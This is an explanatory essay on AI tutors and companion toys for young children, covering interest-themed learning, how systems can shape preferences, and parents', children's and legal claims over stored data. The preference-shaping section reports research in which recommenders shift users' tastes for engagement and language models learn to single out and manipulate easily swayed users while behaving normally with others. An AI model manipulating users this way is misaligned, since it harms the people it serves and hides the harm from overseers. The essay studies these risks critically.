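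Trials with older pupils are larger and assign the themes at random. In *Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests*, Walkington (2013) gave 145 ninth-graders, aged about 14, one unit of algebra in a tutoring program. Half got ordinary story problems, and half got versions of the same problems based on their interests in areas such as sport, music and films. The second group solved problems faster and more accurately. Education Week (2012) reports that struggling students in particular tried harder and did better.

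*Generative AI in the Classroom* (2025) is the trial with pupils closest to Omar's age. In it, 114 German primary pupils did maths using either standard materials or ones GPT-4 had adapted to their interests. The adapted materials led to higher motivation and better performance. The pupils were probably older than eight, though, because the tasks involved fractions.

For children under eight, studies of language models mostly show that such teaching is possible. The ten children with the storytelling robot learned an average of 2.6 of their four words. They recognised 2.8 words in a picture test at the end. Guessing probably explains little of that score, because a child who knew 2.4 words and guessed the rest from four pictures each would average 2.8. But the study had no comparison group that went without the robot or heard the same words in stories on neutral themes, so nobody knows how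 much the themes contributed.

Chen and colleagues tried their app with 12 children, 14 parents and 13 experts, but studied participants' opinions and experiences rather than how much the children learned. *Our Coding Adventure* (Ruskov, 2025) uses language models to help teachers write stories about preschoolers' favourite topics for use with a coding robot. The children never talk to the model, which avoids many of the risks of AI toys, but Ruskov had not yet tested the method in classrooms.

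The evidence that a favourite theme helps young children learn is weak. The toddler studies that found a benefit come from one group of researchers and tested only word learning, and the best trials involve much older pupils. There is better reason to expect a favourite theme to hold a child's attention. That justifies offering one when the drawbacks are small, but it does not support a company's claim that its themes make children learn faster.

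### When a theme gets in the way

A theme can make a sum harder by adding details that the child has to ignore. Suppose Omar's tutor says, "A green engine with six wheels leaves at four o'clock with 8 passengers, and 5 more get on. How many passengers are there?" Only two of the four numbers matter. Vessonen (2025), writing about elementary school maths, warns that unnecessary information can make a task much harder. A child who loves trains may be especially likely to be distracted by the wheels.

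The theme also has to suit the maths. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, 2026) describes a study in which seven middle-school teachers used ChatGPT to adapt problems for 521 pupils. ChatGPT suggested Minecraft, a game built from square blocks, for a lesson on circles. Pupils also wanted references to a particular game or character, and problems about video games in general were often not specific enough for them. *Personalizing Algebra to Students' Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System* found that the benefit of personalising problems may depend on how much pupils already use numbers in their hobby. For a six-year-old, counting the seats in a train carriage probably makes better use of an interest in trains than putting a picture of a train next to the sum.

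Even a theme that matches a pupil's interests can backfire. *The Effect of an Intervention Personalizing Mathematics* (Walkington, Bernacki and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 458 students from middle school to college, some of whom wrote their own algebra problems about careers or popular culture. They did better on a later test than those who solved ordinary problems, once the researchers allowed for how much work each student had done. But secondary pupils who wrote about popular culture enjoyed maths less, possibly because writing problems is hard work.

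None of these studies compared an outdated theme with a neutral one for young children. Whether a tutor should guess a theme depends on how likely the guess is to be right. Suppose a child solves five more sums in a hundred with the right theme than with a neutral one, and five fewer with the wrong theme. Guessing then helps only if the guess is right more than half the time. If the child solves ten fewer with the wrong theme, the guess has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. In the earlier example, the toy's best guess for Bea in the fourth week had a 50% chance of being right, so a tutor in that position should ask her or use plain counters.

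The robot study shows how quickly a list of themes can go out of date. Parents supplied the themes before the eight days began, but said their children's interests shifted from day to day. Sarah started a story about a beach, then asked for the next one to be about a mermaid. Antony and colleagues suggest checking in regularly with parents and letting the child pick from a short list.

### Telling dislike from boredom, tiredness and difficulty

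A child who stops cooperating may be objecting to the theme, the task or the machine. In the robot study, parents kept diaries and recorded seven sessions in which a child was frustrated. They blamed two on a lack of interest that day and most of the rest on the robot failing to hear or respond properly. One boy said the robot didn't want to talk to him after it misheard his request for another story.

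Delay alone can lose a child's attention. An early version of the robot took about ten seconds to reply, and children became frustrated, talked over it or drifted off. Ello makes a reading and maths tutor for ages four to nine, and its *Teaching a child in &lt;1000 ms* (2026) says that a child's attention can wander within even a couple of seconds. Ello has a product to sell, but the robot's problems make the claim plausible.

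Children can also seem to dislike a topic when the material is too difficult. Early robot stories set in space introduced "moon", "crater" and "gravity" together. Children liked the stories at first but then had trouble following them. Software that tracked only attention might have registered this as a loss of interest in space. The researchers limited each story to one new word and moved the stories to familiar places such as playgrounds.

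Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Peers4U*, showed eight children, aged nearly six to seven, other children's solutions to maths tasks. The children often skipped solutions that were very simple or similar to their own. When a solution was too advanced for them, some misread it or thought it was wrong. Seven of the eight wanted to talk about methods that were new to them.

These observations suggest what a tutor should look for, although nobody has tested the whole list with young children.

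| Likely cause | What the tutor would see | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The child has gone off the theme | Right answers at the usual rate, but complaints about the topic or requests for another | Change the theme and keep the same kind of sum |
| The task is too easy | Quick right answers, skipping ahead | Keep the theme and move to the next step |
| The task is too hard | Errors on one kind of sum, while older skills hold up | Keep the theme and give a hint or a smaller step |
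| The child is tired | Slower answers and more errors on everything, including sums the child knows well | Stop, and try again tomorrow |
| The machine has failed | Trouble straight after a delay or a misheard answer | Apologise briefly and repeat the question |

The signs overlap. A bored child can make careless mistakes, and a tired one may say that trains are stupid. The tutor learns most by changing one thing and seeing whether the trouble goes away.

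### Omar drops trains for cats

On Monday and Tuesday, Omar does 12 sums about trains, all with answers up to ten, and gets 11 right. On Wednesday the tutor moves on to sums with answers above ten, and he gets two of six right. Then he says, "No more trains. I want cats."

A badly designed tutor would respond to the request and the mistakes at once by switching to cats and going back to sums like 3 + 2. Omar would get all six right and cheer up. The log would then show 33% right with trains on Wednesday and 100% with cats, and the tutor would store cats as his new favourite. But Omar might have enjoyed any theme that came with easier sums.

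His request is also weaker evidence that he has lost interest in trains because it followed a run of mistakes. Suppose a child who still likes trains asks for a new theme 40% of the time after a run of mistakes, but only 10% of the time after a run of successes. Suppose also that a child who has lost interest asks 60% of the time in either case. If the tutor starts out considering both equally likely, a request after a run of successes makes it 86% likely that the child has lost interest, but a request after a run of mistakes makes it only 60% likely.

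The tutor should still give him cats straight away, because he asked and switching does no harm. It should keep the same skill, step and numbers. The train version of 8 + 5 had eight passengers in a carriage with ten seats, and five more getting on. Now eight cats are asleep in a basket with room for ten, and five more arrive. How many of them fit in the basket, and how many have to sleep on the floor? Two fit and three don't, so there are ten cats in the basket and three on the floor, which makes 13.

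If Omar still gets these wrong, the sums were probably too hard, whether or not he likes trains. The tutor can then go back to pairs that make ten, still using the cats in their basket. If he is upset, the tutor should give him an easy sum first or let him stop, and should not treat the session as evidence of what he likes.

On Thursday and Friday, the tutor can find out more without pushing trains on him. Before each short set it asks, "Trains, cats or something else?", changing the order each time. It mixes familiar and new kinds of sum in the same way whatever he picks, so choosing cats never gets him easier work.

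| | If he now prefers cats | If he wanted a break from hard sums |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of the day | Usually cats | Trains about as often as before |
| After familiar sums about trains | Often asks for cats | Seldom asks to change |
| After hard sums about cats | Usually stays with cats, though he may ask for help | Often asks to leave cats too |

Both may be true, and two days of choices are too few to tell. Until there is more evidence, the tutor should record "asked for cats on Wednesday, after four mistakes in six sums", let the entry expire soon, and keep offering trains. It should store his progress in addition separately, so that a change of theme can't reset it. It should also give him a few plain sums now and then, to check whether he can work out 8 + 5 without a basket.

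If asking for a new theme always brought easier sums, Omar could soon learn to ask for one whenever he got stuck. He might ask for rockets on Thursday and sharks on Friday. The tutor would record that his tastes change every day, when he only wanted help with adding past ten.

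## When the system changes what the child likes

Omar's requests for rockets and sharks could mislead the tutor even if his tastes hadn't changed. What a system shows, says or rewards can also change what a child really likes. This is called preference shaping, and in the system's records, it can look just like an ordinary change of taste.

A system can predict a child better by learning faster or by making the child easier to predict. If Bea chooses equally often among four topics, Biscuit's best guess is right 25% of the time. If she comes to choose one of them 70% of the time, the best guess is right 70% of the time, even though the software hasn't improved.

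### A favourite that the toy made

A toy can make a child seem to have a favourite topic when she has none. Suppose Bea likes dinosaurs and volcanoes equally, and each topic starts with one point. For each story, her toy, Biscuit, picks a topic at random, with each topic's chance proportional to its points, and then adds a point to the one it picked.

The first story is equally likely to be about dinosaurs or volcanoes. If it is about dinosaurs, dinosaurs then have two of the three points, so the second story has a two-thirds chance of being about them too. The chance of two dinosaur stories in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. The chance of two volcano stories is the same, so the chance of one of each is also one in three.

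This pattern continues, so after 100 stories every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. Of the 101 possible splits, 52 give one topic at least 75 stories. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one topic gets at least three-quarters of the stories. If Biscuit had tossed a fair coin each time, the chance of one topic getting at least 75 of 100 stories would be less than one in a million.

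The first story shown has a large effect on the eventual mix. If it happens to be about dinosaurs, dinosaur stories have a 44% chance of ending up with at least three-quarters of the showings, while volcano stories have a 6% chance.

If Bea finishes 80% of the stories on each topic, counting finished stories will favor whichever topic Biscuit offers more often. Dividing the number she finishes by the number offered for each topic corrects this, because both scores stay at 80% however often the toy offers either one. Putting both topics on a menu would also show that she likes them equally.

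So far only the log has changed. But if Bea's parents read in the toy's report that she loves dinosaurs, they may buy her a dinosaur book and take her to see the skeletons at a museum. She may then come to prefer dinosaurs, which would make the report true.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Many systems learn from one choice at a time, so their training doesn't reward them for changing what a user will like next month. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding a second layer of learning can remove this protection. They used population-based training, in which several copies of a program learn side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, with small random changes to their settings.

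In one test, the program had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable from then on, and so easier to guess. Programs almost never accepted the bigger error now to get smaller ones later under ordinary training, but they often did when training involved selection between copies, especially in large populations.

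Suppose a toy company tries several versions of its software and keeps the one with the best monthly figures. If one version happens to narrow children's tastes, even without being instructed to, and children then play longer or become easier to predict, the company may keep that version without knowing why it did well.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that a user's interest in a topic grows whenever the recommender puts it at the top, and that users who dislike the top article visit less often. Selection between copies made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs with an accuracy above 60%. The simulation shows that selection can speed up changes in users' interests, but it can't show how much real users change, because the researchers built the drift into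 it.

The simulated recommender could also become more accurate by driving away users who were hard to predict. A toy's measured accuracy would rise too if children who often change their minds stopped playing with it. A company should therefore check whether accuracy has risen for the children who still play with the toy, or only because the children who were hard to predict have left.

Judging a system only on the next choice isn't a complete safeguard. In another of the tests, cooperating lowered the program's reward on the current turn but raised it on the next. One kind of program, designed to account for only the current turn, mostly cooperated in three runs out of five, even without selection between copies. To prevent this, the researchers proposed repeatedly moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This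 largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### How easily children's preferences move

Choosing may change what a child likes. Alex Silver, Lisa Feigenson and colleagues tested 189 infants in seven experiments for *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020). Medical Xpress' *Babies' random choices become their preferences* (2020) describes the basic design. A baby aged 10 to 20 months crawled to one of two equally bright soft blocks. The researchers took that block away, then let her choose between the block she had passed over and a new one. According to HappyNeuron's *How do our choices influence our preferences?*, 73% of the babies took the new block. When the researchers made the first choice for the baby, this preference for the new block disappeared.

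Existing tastes could explain much of this. If a baby takes block A over block B because she already prefers it, her ranking with a new block C must be ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of those three rankings, she likes C more than B. If the three are equally likely, 67% of babies would take the new block over B even if choosing had changed nothing. This could fully account for an earlier result that The Psychologist describes, in which four-year-olds took the new sticker in 63% of such choices. It would also explain why the effect disappeared when researchers chose the first block, since that choice didn't depend on the baby's tastes. Silver and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the whole series that existing attitudes to the blocks were not the cause.

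Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, dealt with the problem by making the first choice blind. They asked 96 four-year-olds to reach into a stocking that held two toys, differing only in colour, and take one without looking. Half could take either toy, and the rest had to take the one on top. Each child then chose between the toy left in that stocking and a third toy in another stocking. Of the children who had chosen freely, 67% took the third toy, compared with 35% of the others.

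Existing tastes can't explain that gap. But the children weren't allowed to look before their second choice either, so those who had chosen freely may have been avoiding a stocking rather than a toy. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of methods, calls the blind choice an elegant solution but says other shortcomings make the study's results difficult to interpret.

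*Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* (Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues, 2022) reports that blind choices also affected toddlers, in a study of 200 children aged 16 to 36 months. Children aged 26 months or more preferred the toy they had chosen to a neutral toy, and the neutral toy to the one they had rejected. The data from younger children were evidence against any such effect. That finding fits poorly with the results from infants, unless babies have to see what they are turning down for a choice to change their preferences.

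When Biscuit asks "Dinosaurs or a song?", Bea's answer might therefore make the other option slightly less appealing. Always pairing the same two topics could exaggerate a small preference, so the toy should vary the pairs. But the experiments used nearly identical toys and tested the children soon afterwards, so they don't show that a four-year-old who turns down one dinosaur story will like dinosaurs less next week.

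Other methods change preferences over longer periods. In 2006 Gregory Hanley and colleagues, working with adults with developmental disabilities, weakened preferences by giving people extended access to an item and strengthened them by pairing items with rewards. The weakening may only have been satiation. Pairing items with rewards is closer to what happens when a toy gives stickers for playing a particular game.

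Repeatedly taking items away can have the opposite effect, as it did for all three participants in *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children*. The researchers chose the items at random from those each participant liked moderately, and kept taking them away for 60 to 75 days. A toy that keeps mentioning a story Bea can't hear until her parents pay for it might have a similar effect, though three participants are too few to tell how often this happens.

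Some preference changes last for months without any reward. In *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*, adults did a task in which they responded to a cue when certain items appeared. Afterwards, one group chose those items over comparable ones about 56% of the time, and the preference was about as strong three months later. In a second group, which saw a different kind of cue, the preference disappeared within a month.

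However, children's preferences don't always change. *Do Smiling Faces Change Children's Minds?* tested 61 children aged three to six by pairing neutral shapes with faces showing positive or negative emotions, and found no overall effect on which shapes the children preferred. Only the older children who had seen several different examples came to prefer the shapes paired with positive faces. A cheerful voice may therefore do little by itself to make a four-year-old like a topic.

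None of these experiments involved a talking toy, and evidence from recommender systems in everyday use is mixed. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reports little consensus on the long-term effects of these systems. Quantitative studies had found little sign of "filter bubbles", in which a system isolates users by showing them more of what they already follow, but ethnographers and others had reached different conclusions. A young child who relies on adults or a toy for new topics may be easier to influence than an adult who can search the internet, but nobody has measured the difference.

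### Estimating influence before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users before they release it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose, so that it learns how preferences develop.
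2. Use the model to simulate how the same users would change under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe.
4. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from those.

They used two rough standards of safety, the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random. Random recommendations remove the influence of the recommender's aims, but what the user sees can still change their preferences.

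The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The scores below measure, in three ways, how well the items users chose suited their tastes.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | –0.08 | –1.09 |
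| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned for engagement scored best when judged by users' tastes at the time. But it had changed those tastes so much that the items users chose were worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which would matter to a company paid by the hour of use.

In those tests, the recommenders learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions using only the model's estimates, as a real company would have to. The model still ranked the penalised version first, but it estimated the unpenalised version's total score at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could pick the better design and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

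The researchers designed the environment so that a recommender could benefit from changing people's preferences. They also assumed that they knew how a preference leads to a choice. That assumption would be harder to defend for a four-year-old who picks things because they are new, or names the last option she heard.

### Why no simple target works

Even a perfect forecast of how a toy would change Bea's preferences wouldn't settle whether it should change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets the estimation problem aside by assuming that the system has full information about a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them. In the paper, a system influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had never acted.

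Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system shows him at –100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. After three, the total is +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two sets of preferences and no way back from the second. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, the change always gives a higher total over a long enough planning period, because the initial loss happens only once and the gain continues.

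The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first reading lesson and then loves books. Most people would want the system to change her preferences and leave Bob's alone, but the mathematics is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show which change is good.

The paper compares eight targets that a designer might give a system.

| What the system aims for | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
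| Satisfy the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to create preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more freedom to change the person |
| Satisfy the preferences the person started with | It can hold the person to old wishes, even ones that now make them unhappy |
| Satisfy the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping the person develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
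| Satisfy current preferences, but only in ways that leave their development unchanged | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| Consider only the next step | It may choose clickbait, and it can't plan anything useful |
| Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person into someone who rejects it |
| Act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off as with no action | One disagreement can rule out everything |

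Most of these targets leave out some version of the person, so the system can score well while leaving that version worse off. The last one includes every version, but it lets a single version's objection block a change that nearly all the others would welcome. If Bea hates counting games today, a tutor using that target might never be allowed to help her enjoy them.

Carroll and colleagues didn't prove that a ninth target would also fail, and they point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Later work gives more reason to worry about the first target in the table. In 2025 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported training language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the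 rest. An average over all users could easily hide this, and some children using a toy will be easier to sway than others.

### Which influence is acceptable

Parents and teachers shape children's preferences all the time. Bea's father shapes hers when he reads her a dinosaur book, and a good tutor should sometimes make a child like maths more. A toy that offers only what Bea already likes can still influence her, by keeping her interested in dinosaurs for longer than she otherwise would be. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them, and they generally prefer the first. That is a sensible rule for software, but designers still have to judge the influence that remains.

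One possible standard is what the child would have liked without the system. A company could measure this by randomly giving some families a version of the toy that picks topics by chance from the same list, and giving others no toy until later. After two months, a researcher would ask all the children to choose between pairs of pictures or books, away from the toy. The test has to be separate because the toy may have influenced the choices recorded in its log.

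The researcher should count how many children in each group have one dominant favourite, rather than compare group averages. Averages would miss the kind of influence in the points example, because about as many children would drift towards volcanoes as towards dinosaurs, and the average liking for each would stay the same. If the true shares of children with a dominant favourite were 20% with random topics and 35% with the normal toy, the study would need about 140 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

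Such a trial can show that a toy changes children, but not whether the change is bad. Without the toy, Bea might have spent the time watching adverts.

Another standard is whether a parent, or the child when she is older, endorses the change. Parents can say at set-up which changes they would welcome, such as more interest in counting. The app can show them each month which topics the toy raised and which the child raised. It shouldn't just report that "Bea loves dinosaurs", because parents may approve of an interest more readily if they think it started with her.

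Approval after a preference has changed is weaker evidence, because the influence may have produced the approval too. Someone whom a system has turned into a conspiracy theorist may be glad that it did. Approval counts for more if a parent also agreed beforehand, and if the child still likes the new topic after a few weeks without the toy. A four-year-old can't usefully say whether she is glad that her tastes changed, so a company would have to ask families again years later. How much weight to give the child's later view is a separate moral question.

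Breadth of experience is the easiest of the three standards to monitor. A company can calculate the effective number of topics its toy suggests, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each topic's share of suggestions. Eight topics suggested equally often give a score of 8. If dinosaurs make up 75% of suggestions and the other seven topics split the rest equally, the score falls to about 1.8, even though all eight still appear. The count should leave out the child's own requests. A girl who asks for dinosaurs every day for a year may have an intense interest, as many young children do, and the toy shouldn't try to steer her away from it.

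These standards can give different results. Suppose Omar's tutor gets him to enjoy sums. Biscuit keeps bringing up bin lorries until Bea's week-long craze has lasted a term. Biscuit also talks about a new space character, sold as an extra, until Bea asks her parents to buy it. A trial comparing these systems with a toy that picks topics at random could detect all three changes. Omar's parents would presumably welcome the first. Bea's parents might not mind the second, but a breadth score would show that bin lorries were crowding out other topics. The space character could pass the breadth test because it adds a topic, yet many parents would object to this change most.

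A maker should therefore use the trial to find out how its toy changes what children like, then judge those changes by whether parents agreed to them beforehand and how broad the toy's suggestions are. The space character is a simpler case, because the toy shouldn't advertise to Bea at all.

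## Whose wishes count: the child now, the child later, parents and the law

A company could know exactly what a child wants today, be sure that its toy didn't cause her to want it, and still not know whether to do as she asks.

Suppose Bea has turned five. For most of last month, she and Biscuit made up stories about Captain Pip, a pirate otter who gets seasick. This afternoon her friend Sam said that Pip was for babies. As soon as Sam has gone home, Bea tells Biscuit, "Delete Pip. Delete all of it." Her father overhears and wants to keep the stories, because he likes them and remembers Bea throwing away a drawing and crying for it the next morning. The company's servers hold the text of 14 stories, a note that Bea often asks for Pip, and transcripts of everything she said while inventing him, including that she hates her new school.

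### What Bea wants today

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, supports taking Bea's request seriously. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give those views "due weight" according to her age and maturity. The UN committee that oversees the convention discourages governments from setting a minimum age for this right, because even children who can't yet talk can show what they want. Under Article 5, parents should guide a child in a way that suits her "evolving capacities", so they should let her make more decisions as she becomes able to.

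On this view, Bea's wish matters in itself, not only as a clue to what will make her happy. Even if her father could prove she would be just as happy with Pip still on the server, he would owe her a good reason for refusing.

But Bea may not know what she is asking for. "Delete" could mean that she never wants to hear about Pip again, or only that Biscuit mustn't mention him in front of Sam. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues in *What Is a Child?* (1999) that children haven't yet formed the settled principles that make an adult's decision fully the adult's own. If so, it's unclear why Bea's embarrassment about Pip today should count for more than her love of him last month.

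Schapiro's own account partly answers this, since she sees play as a way for children to try out who they might be. Dropping Pip is part of that, so adults have less reason to overrule Bea here than over bedtime or medicine. Giving her wishes due weight also doesn't mean they always decide the matter. Biscuit can stop mentioning Pip at once, because Bea can undo that by asking for him. It can then ask one question to find out what she meant: "Shall I just stop talking about Pip, or throw the stories away too?" If she wants the stories thrown away, the harder problem remains, because nobody can undo that.

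### What Bea may want later

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. A young child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a career, but adults can violate them by removing the choice before she grows up. One of his examples was a court case about Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

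Feinberg's argument seems to give Bea's father some support, because she can delete the stories at 15 if he keeps them, whereas she could never read them if he deleted them. But keeping records can also have irreversible effects. The security researchers who got into bondu's console could read children's past conversations, and deleting a conversation after a stranger has read it does not undo that. An adult Bea might well prefer that no company had ever kept a transcript of her at five.

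The philosopher Claudia Mills criticised Feinberg's idea in 2003, arguing that no upbringing can keep every future open and that trying to may give a child only a shallow taste of everything. Years of violin practice close off other pursuits, yet few people think this wrongs the child. If every choice closes off something, Bea's father can't use the number of open options to decide whether 14 stories outweigh the risk of a leak.

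A defender of the right can answer that it covers only what an adult needs to run her own life, such as an education, her health and control over information about herself. This narrower version is more useful to a designer. Under it, whether the otter stories survive hardly matters, but whether a company still has the transcripts matters a good deal.

### Weighing one Bea against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change over time score each option by how much their past, present and future selves value it, then take a weighted average. He wrote about people choosing for themselves, but Bea's father could use the same method. The scores here, out of ten, are invented. In the first total, last month's Bea counts for 10%, today's for 60% and the older Bea for 30%. In the second, the weights are 10%, 40% and 50%.

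| | Bea last month | Bea today | Bea when older | Total, favouring today | Total, favouring later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 0 | 10 | 4 | **7.2** | 6.0 |
| Leave Pip in the toy | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Give the stories to her father and delete the rest | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | **7.2** |

The method doesn't supply the weights, so Bea's father could pick weights that give the answer he already wanted. There is also no common unit for comparing the selves, so nobody can show that ten points for today's Bea are worth the same as ten for last month's.

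Still, he can check how much the result depends on the weights. With these scores, leaving Pip in the toy can come first only if last month's Bea counts for more than half, which is hard to justify. That leaves the other two options. If last month's Bea counts for 10%, deleting everything comes first only when today's Bea counts for more than 55%. Different scores would move that threshold.

When her father guesses what the older Bea will want, he should assume that Biscuit doesn't bring Pip up. If Biscuit keeps mentioning Pip, that may lead her to love him again and be glad that the stories survived.

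### What parents know, and what they want

Bea's father knows about Sam's remark and the drawing, neither of which is in Biscuit's log. He also knows who was speaking. In the University of Cambridge observations of children with Gabbo, the toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. A toy that can't reliably tell who gave an order shouldn't permanently delete anything without an adult's confirmation.

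He knows less about what Bea plays at school, and his idea of what she likes may be a month old. He also wants a souvenir for himself. A parent who says "she'll want it one day" may be speaking for the child or for himself, perhaps without knowing which. The app can help by asking two separate questions: does Bea want this gone, and would you like a copy?

Parents seem to want a lot of control. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged four to 15 about an imagined AI play partner. Nine felt they would have to work actively to keep it safe. Between them, the parents wanted to choose its characters, limit its time, monitor conversations and receive regular summaries. One wanted an alert whenever the child left the agreed story or showed negative or "overwhelmingly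 positive" feelings. Another suggested sliders that would show the model's assumptions about its user and let a parent correct them. That would be a good way to catch an outdated preference.

Nine of these parents had graduate or professional degrees, and none was reacting to a real product. The interviewers had also mentioned parental control when they described the idea. The study shows what some well-educated parents ask for when they imagine such a toy, but Oh and colleagues didn't interview any children, who might object to a regular newsletter about them.

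Bea's remark about school shows the conflict. Her father would want to know, and he may be able to help. But she may have told Biscuit because she thought a toy wouldn't pass it on. Oh and colleagues warn that close monitoring can clash with children's growing need for privacy. They recommend short summaries instead of full transcripts, and monitoring that children can see and discuss. When a child mentions something like trouble at school, they want the AI to direct the child to a trusted person. Biscuit could say, "That sounds hard. Could you tell Dad?"

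Alerts may also be less useful than parents hope. Suppose Bea makes 200 remarks in a session, plays three times a week, and the software wrongly flags one remark in a hundred. Her father gets six false alerts a week. If she says something truly worrying once every two months, he gets about 50 false alerts for each real one, and he will probably have stopped reading them by then. The Cambridge researchers' advice to keep AI toys in shared family rooms avoids much of this problem. A parent in the room still overhears the child, but she can see that he is there.

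### American federal law

In the United States, Bea's father has the legal right to review what the company has collected about her, refuse further use and order deletion, but Bea does not. These rights come from the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR, 2013, with 2025 amendments), known as COPPA, which covers online services for children under 13. A company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child. "Often asks for Pip" counts as personal information once the company attaches it to Bea's account.

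Her father can't make the company keep Pip, though. Companies may keep children's information only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must publish a written policy that states why they collect the information, the business need for keeping it and when they will delete it. Federal Trade Commissioner Bedoya (2025) explained that the agency had repeatedly sued companies that apparently never deleted children's data. In 2023, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and failed to fully honour parents' deletion requests.

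The maker chooses the length of the timeframe. The law firm Fenwick advises in *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* that a company with a business need may count a specific period from the child's last use or the end of a subscription. If a child uses a toy for three years, its maker could then keep her first week's conversations for more than three years.

To delete information, a company must make it impossible to retrieve in the normal course of business, so hiding Pip from Biscuit isn't deletion. If a parent orders a child's information deleted, the company may end the service. A father who can only delete everything might lose Biscuit along with Pip, so makers should let families delete one character at a time.

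COPPA lets a company build a profile of a particular child if a parent consents. Without consent, the company can use a device identifier to personalise content, but not to build such a profile. It can also process a recording of a child's voice without consent if it collects nothing else, uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. The rule has no provisions on affection, pleading or other emotional design.

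### California's three laws

SB 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, regulates conversation more than data. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, prevent sexually explicit material and have a protocol for conversations about suicide. The law lets companies decide what their chatbots remember and delete.

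In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law, a successor to SB 243 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and adds much stricter ones from 1 July 2027. The law sets no separate date for the removal, but California laws usually take effect on 1 January. If the removal takes effect on that date, children will have neither set of protections for six months, although the suicide protocol will remain.

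From July, a companion chatbot that allows children must have memory of past conversations turned off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. Notifications are also off by default, with use limited to one hour a session and two hours a day. But the law doesn't count information needed to "enable user preferences" as memory. A bedtime that a parent typed in is surely a preference. A note such as "often asks for Pip", which software extracted from last month's conversations, is a doubtful case. If companies read the exception broadly, they could keep most of what this kind of toy remembers without asking anyone.

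Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Parents can't waive this requirement. Companies can't sell a child's information or use it to target advertising at her in conversation, but they may show a labelled advert based on an interest in a product that she mentioned in the same session.

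The law gives Bea no right to delete Pip, and a company that has warned a parent about an imminent risk of self-harm must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Enforcement may be weak for toys because most AI toy makers probably have less than $500 million in annual revenue, and companies that small don't need an independent audit before 2032.

The proposed pause on AI toys also survived, and runs until 1 January 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives no starting date, so the pause should also begin on 1 January 2027. In early December, Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026) still described it as a future change. The pause bans making and selling the toys but not using them, so a family that already owns Biscuit can keep it. A tutoring app isn't a toy because it isn't a physical product. The ban covers only toys with a companion chatbot, defined as one that can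 sustain a relationship over several interactions, so a maker might argue that a toy with no memory falls outside it.

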